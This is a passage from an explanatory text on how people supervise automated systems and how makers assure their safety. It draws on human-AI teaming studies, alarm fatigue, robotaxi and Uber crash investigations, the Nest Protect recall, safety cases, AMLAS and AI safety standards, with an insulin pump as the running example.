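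Performance improved with more automation when the machine worked properly (tau = 0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, those used to more automation did worse (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also declined with more automation (−0.29), though four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no change and two found an improvement.

The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the automation ranged from interpreting information to choosing an action, with figures of 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that a pump user who sees a forecast and works out her own dose would cope better with a failure than one who receives a recommended dose. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the −0.90 appears to come from two experiments. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and critics doubt that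 results from simple tasks can predict how trained staff will manage a complex plant.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI, people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person received the AI's output and made the final decision. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

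| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but when the AI was better than the people, their involvement made the results worse. Explaining the AI's output or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average.

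In one of the experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

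Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects and s the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. The combined accuracy is

(1 − e)(1 − s) + ec,

so the person improves it only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s. With the reviews, e was 0.27. If people corrected a fifth of the errors, they must have spoiled about 13 per cent of the correct answers to end up at 69 per cent. The condition becomes much harder to meet as machines improve. If a machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, a person who corrects half its errors still reduces accuracy if she spoils more than one correct decision in 20,000. Counting every error equally is too simple for a pump, of course, because a delayed small dose does much less harm than an overdose.

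These experiments mostly involved choices between fixed options, such as labelling an image, and hardly any resembled supervising a moving machine. They also gave the person and the AI much the same information, whereas a pump user often has information that her pump lacks, such as that she is about to go for a run. In the meal-detection trial, participants or an investigator changed more than half of the recommended doses, so people do not always accept a device's recommendations.

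### Alarms that people stop answering

Designers often use alarms so that the operator does not have to watch continuously. Bainbridge accepted that rare events require alarms, but warned that many at once confuse the operator.

In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, counted the alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including about 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 89 per cent were false. Staff who hear so many alarms start to answer late, turn the volume down or stop answering, which is known as alarm fatigue.

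In laboratory experiments, James Bliss and colleagues told people what share of alarms would be real, then interrupted them with alarms during a demanding task. Most participants answered roughly that share of the alarms. This is a poor strategy, since someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones should answer all of them or none, depending on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Such behaviour can make a more sensitive monitor less safe. The pump monitor in the earlier false-alarm calculation detected 95 per cent of hazards at one setting, but only 0.9 per cent of its alarms were real. A user who answered 0.9 per cent of them would respond to fewer than one hazard in 100. At the strictest setting, the monitor detected only 60 per cent of hazards, but 37 per cent of its alarms were real, so a user who answered 37 per cent of them would respond to about 22 per cent of hazards.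 The experiments did not test alarms that are almost always false, and people may behave differently when their lives are at stake. Still, a designer who chooses a setting by detection rate alone ignores whether the user will respond to the alarms.

People who trust a very reliable alarm stop looking at the readings behind it, so they are less likely to notice a hazard that it misses. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A pump that loses its sensor should immediately display a fault instead of continuing to display the last reading.

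### One person supervising several machines

Remote supervision is cheap only if one person can look after many machines. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate, which they called fan-out. If a machine can run for a time N without attention and then needs a person for a time A, she can supervise about

N/A + 1

machines. A delivery vehicle that drives for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help gives 57/3 + 1 = 20.

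That is an upper limit, because it assumes that no two vehicles need help at once. If driving times and call lengths vary at random (following exponential distributions), a vehicle waits an average of about nine minutes for the operator in a fleet of 20 and about two minutes in a fleet of ten. These averages also assume that the requests are independent. A snowstorm or a faulty update could make every vehicle request help at once, and the last of 20 would then wait almost an hour.

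The operator also needs time to understand each situation. Bainbridge's plant operators took at least a quarter of an hour to understand the state of one plant, and an operator who moves between vehicles has to start again with each call. More automation does not always reduce this understanding. Two of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used unmanned aircraft, and neither found that operators knew less about the situation when automation did more.

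One person can therefore help many machines if each of them can wait safely. A delivery robot stopped on a pavement can usually wait safely. A hospital pump that has suspended insulin can wait for a nurse only for a limited time. A vehicle that needs an answer within three seconds cannot rely on a remote operator who is also watching other vehicles.

### What helps supervisors

Monitoring drivers' attention clearly makes them more attentive. Between the first and second Volvo experiments, the typical share of glances away from the road that lasted more than two seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 per cent. The reminders escalated from a silent message to a red icon with gentle braking, and in the third experiment to a loud warning that the system had switched off. About a quarter of the drivers in the third experiment still hit the obstacle.

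In daily use, drivers also adapt to the monitoring. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with owners of Teslas with automated steering. One driver had forgotten to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car told him to take over. Another found it hard to prove that his hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the system off. A sensor that measures force on the wheel can confirm that a driver is touching it, but not that the driver would intervene if needed.

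Practice has better support, at least for speed. Drivers were about a second faster at their second take-over, which is a large gain compared with the average of 2.7 seconds. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impossible. Airlines similarly train pilots in how the automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times. With her clinician's agreement, a pump user could calculate her own doses one day a month, although her glucose control might be somewhat worse that day.

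Practice with one failure may not prepare people for another. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five hit the bag later. Bainbridge acknowledged that nobody can rehearse unknown faults, so she recommended teaching general strategies for finding out what is wrong.

Telling people about a device's limits is necessary but seems weak by itself. Drivers in the third Volvo experiment had watched videos of the relevant risks up to two weeks earlier, but half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced their expectations more. Victor and colleagues conclude that a carmaker should either design the car not to depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge throughout.

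Another possibility is to have the automation supervise the person. In *Adaptive automation*, participants steered in a driving simulator, and in one condition the automation took over while an eye tracker showed that they were looking away. This arrangement keeps the person in practice and leaves the monitoring to the machine, which is better suited to it. The evidence so far is preliminary, because each drive lasted under six minutes on a track without traffic or emergencies, and the tracker sometimes lost sight of a driver's eyes. In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of systems that shift tasks between people and machines, Johnson (2025) reports that these systems reliably reduce workload and moderately improve performance.

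Dividing the task in advance might also work better than having a person review everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI. The combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results this could easily be chance. A closed-loop pump with announced meals already divides the work this way.

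### From a short experiment to years of use

Almost all the studies of take-over time used driving simulators, and only five of the 129 took place in a real car. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads, but not necessarily the number of seconds. People in a simulator may be slower because they cannot get hurt, but knowing that something is likely to happen during the session probably makes them faster.

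Results from test tracks are mixed. The Volvo drivers did badly when they had to recognise an obstacle without a warning. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2022), in *Automation aftereffects*, tested drivers who received a request to take over before a road-works zone. All of them took over in good time and none crashed, whether the car had been driving itself for a short or a long period. The researchers did not find the large after-effects reported in simulator studies. Drivers' performance therefore seems to depend largely on whether the car gives a clear and early request. Earlier findings on how partial automation affects workload and glances away from the road are also mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

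Experiments differ from routine use most in how often failures occur, because experimenters have to produce one within an hour or so. If a good driving system needed the driver to intervene once in 10,000 hours, someone who drove 300 hours a year would wait about 33 years to intervene for the first time. Observing the system's first failure for each of 100 such drivers would take more than 3,000 years of driving. No experiment has tested attention after such a long period without trouble, and there is little reason to expect it to be better than after 30 minutes. A system that makes small mistakes every week may keep its user more alert, and it gives her practice in correcting it.

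Makers of connected devices could collect some of the missing evidence. An insulin pump can record when each alarm sounded, when the user responded and how the user's glucose changed in the meantime. Data from 100,000 pumps would soon show how response time changes between the first month and the third year of use, and how many alarms during the night fail to wake anyone.

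## Investigations of incidents

Investigators start with a failure that happened in ordinary use. They use logs, video and interviews to establish what the device decided, what its fallback did, what a person could have done, and why earlier evidence had not revealed the problem. Unlike experimenters, they cannot choose which failures to study.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

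On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras.

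The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. None of the sensors failed, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
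| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly lost track of this object's steady sideways movement towards the car's lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that someone would cross there only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

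The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

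A rough calculation suggests that the prediction error mattered more than the delay. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If braking had instantly reached Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have fallen from 39 to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop in time within both limits, the software had to predict the collision about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

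The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but they suggest that a simpler, separate safeguard could have saved her.

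That left the operator in the driver's seat to prevent the crash. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds before impact until about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. In a police test at the site, an officer could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away. An attentive driver who took over 2.7 seconds after the first radar detection, the average take-over time, would have had about 55 metres left and needed about 22 to stop. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

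The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched her recordings before the crash, although the company had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Her inattention resembles the fading attention found in laboratory studies, except that nobody reminded her to look up.

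Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times without hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the collision rate was probably below about one in 17,000 runs. In 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car, which may have made other drivers look like the main danger. But Uber already knew that people crossing away from crosswalks were a hazard. Its operators routinely met them, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Uber did not require its software to expect such pedestrians.

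After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

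### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about six metres and seriously injuring her.

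After a collision, Cruise's software used details such as the point of impact, the other people or vehicles involved and the apparent severity to decide what to do. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would often pull over out of traffic but in other cases stay where it was. In this collision, the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise later added that a map error had contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

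In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined several timelines from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The combined timeline shows that the software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. At close range, the robotaxi's own body largely hid her from its laser sensors. According to a passage from the technical report quoted by The Autopian, the software therefore placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

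The manoeuvre that injured her was the car's fallback. Developers of automated vehicles call its goal a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. The side of the road is usually safer than a traffic lane after a scrape with another car, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. The car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a state that its designers wrongly expected to be safer.

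An insulin pump could fail in the same way if it lost its sensor and returned to the preset background rate while the user's glucose was low and falling.

A much simpler check, which compared the motion of the wheels with that of the car, eventually stopped it. One of the front wheels was spinning because the trapped pedestrian resisted the car's movement. The software registered the wheel slip as a fault 5.8 seconds after the impact and brought the car to a halt three seconds later, although it still had not recognised that anyone was underneath. If it had not registered the fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

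Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them. He suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move quickly because earlier robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. He also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. The technical report supports this argument by acknowledging that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

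Koopman and Cruise disagree about the first impact, which Cruise describes as unavoidable. According to the technical report, the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the braking command about half a second later. A human driver could hardly have reacted in time, so "unavoidable" is fair by human standards, but it is less convincing for a machine whose makers cite fast reactions as a safety advantage. The software had also predicted, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, that the Nissan and the pedestrian would follow paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

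The technical report found no hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, in which every part works as designed. Cruise had used the collision software for two years, and the recall covered 950 vehicles, but the problem appeared only after a collision that left a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations, partly because such circumstances were rare. Ordinary test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem. A hazard analysis of the pull-over might have revealed it if someone had asked when moving after a collision would be dangerous.

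Cruise's first two written reports to the federal safety regulator did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it by the next morning. Someone counting crashes from those reports would have recorded an ordinary collision. The fuller public account also depends largely on investigators Cruise hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not assess the safety of the cars. The engineering firm Exponent wrote the technical report, which Cruise published with redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. If he is right, the unflattering details in them are probably reliable, but the reports may omit others.

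Cruise changed the software and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of how its robotaxis responded. They were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it crossed.

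*On Waymo's Traffic Jams* reports that cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes, and that some robotaxis blocked others. Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, writes that a vehicle that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. By that reasoning, a car waiting for confirmation or other help is in a safe state only if it can wait somewhere safe.

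The whole fleet shared the confirmation check, which relied on few cars needing help at the same moment. The blackout caused many cars to request help at once. Each request may have been sensible for the car that made it, but together they arrived faster than staff could answer them, and a backlog formed. Such a backlog outlasts the surge because staff still have to work through the waiting requests. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, including other robotaxis.

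Remote staff could presumably have answered most of the questions easily if they had arrived more slowly. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in groups. Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested several possible explanations, including a loss of wireless communication, cars that rejected every suggestion from staff, and more requests than could be handled. Waymo's account supports the last of these. However, it comes from the company alone and gives no figures for requests, waiting times or cars that blocked traffic.

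Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it began operating, and reports that the rule worked during smaller outages. That experience did not carry over to a larger fleet in a larger outage. Tests of single cars could not have revealed the problem either, because a car tested alone never has to queue behind thousands of others. Crash statistics are also a poor guide, because a stationary robotaxi can delay an ambulance without crashing.

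Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. It also planned to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The software change should reduce the number of requests to staff, but it removes some human checks during blackouts, when traffic is less predictable. The effect on safety depends largely on how often staff had corrected a bad decision, which Waymo's account does not cover. If they had approved almost every crossing, the checks mostly added delay. The cars also need to receive the outage information, and a large power failure can disrupt wireless networks.

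Hospitals could create the same bottleneck with insulin pumps. If every pump on a ward required a nurse to confirm the next dose whenever it lost its network connection, one failed router could leave that nurse with 20 requests at once.

### Nest Protect, 2014: a gesture that could silence an alarm

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) announced a recall of about 440,000 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms that owners could connect to the internet.

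The Nest Wave feature let people temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm near the alarm. This is useful when someone burns toast, and people who cannot easily stop a false alarm may disconnect the device altogether. Nest Wave inferred from sensor data whether a movement was a deliberate command, which raised a safety problem similar to that of modern neural networks, although it was not one. In a statement quoted by Computerworld, Nest acknowledged that the algorithm could misinterpret other movements as a wave. If this happened during a fire, the alarm might not sound immediately.

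When it is unclear whether there is a fire, the safe response is for a smoke alarm to sound. Nest Wave could silence the alarm because of a mistaken inference. The silence was temporary, so the alarm would presumably have sounded later, but a few minutes can matter greatly in a fire.

The people in the house could do little about the fault. They could switch the feature off in the settings, but it was on by default and they had no reason to distrust it. In a fire, people who were awake would probably be moving around to find the exit or fetch children, which could trigger the fault. Anyone still asleep would depend on the alarm to wake them. Nest had added the feature to give users more control, but it could also act when nobody had given a command.

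Nest found the fault by testing, but only after it had started selling the alarm. Its chief executive, Tony Fadell, said that laboratory tests had revealed "a unique combination of circumstances", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing safety fears, Nest will halt sales of its Protect smoke alarm*. The company had received no reports of incidents or injuries when the CPSC announced the recall. The lack of reports was very weak evidence about the hazard, because the alarm had been on sale for less than five months and few homes have a fire in that time, whereas a laboratory can start as many test fires as it needs.

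Nest could disable the gesture feature remotely. In a statement reproduced by ACHR News (2014), the company promised to do so within 24 hours on every alarm with an internet connection and a Nest account, which is much faster than asking hundreds of thousands of people to return a product. But the update could not reach offline alarms until their owners heard about the problem and connected them. A faulty or malicious update sent the same way could also weaken the alarms in many homes at once. When Nest resumed sales without the gesture feature, Green Building Advisor reported that the company could reactivate it remotely if engineers found a solution. An alarm's behaviour could therefore change again without its owner doing anything.

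### Mechanisms and rates

A single well-recorded case can establish that a mechanism exists. The Cruise crash, for example, refutes any claim that pulling over after a collision always reduces risk, however rare such crashes are. Engineers can also test an explanation by simulating the recorded events with one thing changed, as Volvo and Uber did after the Tempe crash. These simulations are better evidence about the cause than about the fix, because Uber's engineers already knew the case when they revised the software. To show that the revision works more generally, they would need to test it on pedestrian movements they had not used in the redesign.

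One case is weak evidence of how often a mechanism causes harm. Suppose a fleet has had one fatal crash. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of fatal crashes over the same distance runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is about 220 times the lowest. Even this range is misleading if the crash is what prompted someone to calculate it. People wouldn't make the same calculation for equally risky fleets that haven't yet had a fatal crash, so the estimates they do make tend to be too high.

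A case also cannot show whether a design prevents more harm than it causes, because investigators rarely examine events in which a safeguard worked. Uber's one-second delay probably prevented some needless hard braking, which can lead to rear-end crashes. Cruise's pull-over maneuver probably moved some cars out of danger after minor collisions. To compare the benefits with the harms, Cruise would have to review every collision after which a car pulled over, including those without injuries, and estimate what would have happened if the car had stayed still.

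A maker can still act on an incident without knowing how often it occurs, by checking whether its own device could fail in the same way. For example, an insulin pump maker could disconnect the sensor in a simulation while glucose is low and falling, and see whether the fallback restarts insulin. It could also change a predicted event from "meal" to "exercise" and check whether the software keeps the earlier glucose readings. These tests take minutes.

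## Safety cases, standards and software updates

A pump maker who has gathered the evidence described so far has a proof about the dose limit, test scores for the predictor, alarm rates for the monitor, results from a small trial and some records of how users respond. Each item covers only part of the risk. A safety case is a structured argument in which the maker explains how these items fit together and which risks they leave uncovered.

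### Claims, arguments and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pump stops delivery within one cycle of a reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are the conditions under which the argument holds. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top and divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The assumptions appear beside the claims they limit.

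The argument is easy to leave out when the evidence looks convincing. A record of 30,000 simulated falls in glucose without a failure supports the claim about the cut-off only if the tested pump runs the same software as the pumps on sale and the simulated falls resemble real ones. Once the maker writes those two conditions down, a reviewer can challenge them.

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a closed-loop pump with a neural glucose predictor. It divides the main claim about the controller into two claims, that the predictor is safe and effective and that the dosing software is safe if the predictions are accurate. Separate teams can then work on each claim. However, some predictions will be wrong, and the dosing claim does not cover those cases. The paper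 partly fills this gap by requiring the controller to stop safely when it cannot guarantee trustworthy control. If a pump has a Simplex-style limit, its maker can make the stronger claim that no prediction, however bad, leads to an overdose. The maker then needs much less evidence about the predictor.

They also mark each place where the safety case depends on a particular patient or population. A threshold that suits adults may be dangerous for a child, so one pump may need several versions of the same argument.

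### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, which the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, the process produces 34 items of evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the stages with a network that detects stop signs:

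1. **Scope.** Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what the component must do. Here it must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames taken within 80 metres of one, report a sign that is not there in less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements for the model.** They translate these into measures a developer can use. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections, and requires at least 0.90. The score must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction.
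3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The team in the example uses German images for a British car, so it has to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. It also keeps a separate set of verification data away from the developers.
4. **Training.** Developers record each choice and the reason for it, then choose among the models that pass their own tests.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on deliberately difficult cases, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They add proofs where the network is small enough.
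6. **Deployment.** Engineers repeat the checks on the device's own hardware, where a converted network may perform worse. They also set up monitoring to detect when an assumption stops being true.

The stages repeat. If verification shows that the model fails in fog, the team may have to collect more data or change the requirements.

The example also shows how a safety requirement can be mistranslated into a test score. A car approaching at 15 metres per second with a camera that records 30 frames a second gets 160 frames over the last 80 metres. Missing 5 per cent of them, or eight, is harmless if they are scattered. But if testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 entirely can also score 95 per cent. A single precision score could make this failure even harder to spot. Paterson and colleagues therefore require a justification that the score captures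 the three safety requirements. The requirement for complete data is also demanding, because the listed conditions form 1,728 combinations.

Teams have applied AMLAS to one system that recommends sepsis treatment and another that raises wildfire alerts. This shows that engineers can follow the method, but not that the resulting products have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment. They still consider it an open question how to define precise safety measures for a model and justify data requirements on safety grounds.

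### A compact case for the insulin pump

Suppose the main claim is that the pump, when used by non-pregnant adults with a named sensor and insulin, causes severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis no more often than an approved conventional closed-loop pump. A short version of the safety case might divide this into four claims.

| Claim | Rests mainly on | Evidence | Assumption to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
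| No output of the predictor can make the pump deliver more insulin than glucose and active insulin allow | Design | Proof of the hand-written limit, plus bench tests | The sensor's error stays within its stated range |
| Predictions are good enough that the limit rarely has to intervene | Testing | Errors measured in each scenario, then a home trial | Future users live much as the participants did |
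| The pump detects a faulty sensor within ten minutes and stops relying on it | Monitoring | Detection and false-alarm rates for faults kept out of development | Real faults resemble the simulated ones |
| The user takes over within 30 minutes of an alarm | The user | Response times recorded over months, including nights | She hears the alarm and still knows how to dose by hand |

The claim about the dose limit has the best evidence, since it rests on a proof, but it assumes a good sensor reading and so depends on the monitor. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the sensor reads dangerously high once in 10,000 hours, the monitor detects 90 per cent of these faults, and the user notices half of the rest. Undetected faults then occur at a rate of

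10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

If each one caused a dangerous failure, the rate would be 50 times the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The multiplication also assumes that the user's chance of noticing the problem does not depend on whether the monitor detected it. If she relies on the same display that caused the monitor to miss it, she may notice nothing, and the rate doubles. A more accurate predictor would not change either figure. A second sensor or a lower cap on active insulin would help more. Finding this out before the pump goes on sale is one of the main benefits of writing the safety case.

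### What the standards require

A maker who writes a safety case can follow several standards for learned components, which vary in how binding they are.

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report and sets no requirements. It describes risk factors and methods for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and for AI as a design tool. It also sorts AI technology into classes, from systems that existing safety standards can handle to those for which no adequate methods are known.
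- TS 22440 is its successor. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* has the subtitle "Requirements", so this series should be more binding than the report. It was still in draft in April 2026, when voting closed on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples. The British standards body BSI describes a scope that includes how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.
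- ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers road vehicles. It requires safety requirements for the AI component, suitable data, an assurance argument and monitoring after release, and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.
- UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles. It requires a complete safety case, an independent assessment and indicators from the field, but leaves the choice of technology to the maker.
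- ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 gives medical-device makers guidance on applying ISO 14971, their general risk-management standard, to machine learning. ISO 14971 has no integrity levels. The maker weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit.
- ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint project of the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. It sets out a development process for learned components in aircraft and air traffic systems, initially for models that no longer change once they are in service.

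These documents differ on whether a learned component may perform a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. TR 5469 treats AI inside a safety function as possible under certain conditions, and TS 22440 includes that use in its scope. Under UL 4600, a maker may use any technology whose safety it can argue convincingly.

The disagreement arises partly because the products differ. An insulin pump can have a hand-written low-glucose cut-off, so a standard that keeps learned software out of that function puts little burden on the maker. Nobody can hand-write a rule that recognises pedestrians in a camera image, so if vehicle standards banned learned components from safety functions, they would also ban automatic braking that depends on such recognition. A pump maker that wants to use a learned cut-off would therefore have to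 show that it prevents harm that a simple rule would not, and could not rely only on the fact that carmakers use learned detectors.

### Which evidence survives a retrained model

A safety case describes one version of a device. When the maker retrains a glucose predictor, for example, only some of the old evidence still applies.

| Evidence for the old version | Value for the new version |
|---|---|
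| Proof of the hand-written dose limit | Still valid if the limit, its inputs and its processor time have not changed |
| Proof about the network | No longer valid, though engineers can check the same property again |
| Scenario test scores | No longer valid, though the test cases remain useful |
| Monitor detection rates | Doubtful, especially if the monitor reads the network's internal values |
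| Clinical trial | Useful to the extent that both versions give the same doses |
| Studies of how users respond to alarms | Mostly valid if alarms are about as frequent and mean the same thing |
| Field record | Evidence about the old version, and only a starting point for the new one |

Designers can therefore make updates much cheaper by keeping the safety argument outside the part they expect to change, as in Simplex and GlucOS.

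Frequent updates also limit how much field evidence a maker can collect on each version. If the maker replaces the predictor every three months, 100,000 pumps accumulate about 2.2 × 10⁸ hours with each version, less than the 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To combine records from several versions, the maker must argue that the versions behave alike in dangerous situations.

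### Regression tests, silent running and staged release

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the old predictor makes 300 bad predictions in 10,000 recorded situations and the new one makes 200, of which 120 are mistakes the old one also made. The new predictor is better on average, but it makes 80 mistakes that the old one did not. Testers should look at those 80 individually, especially any at low glucose. Users may have learned to work around the old predictor's mistakes, but they have no experience with these new ones.

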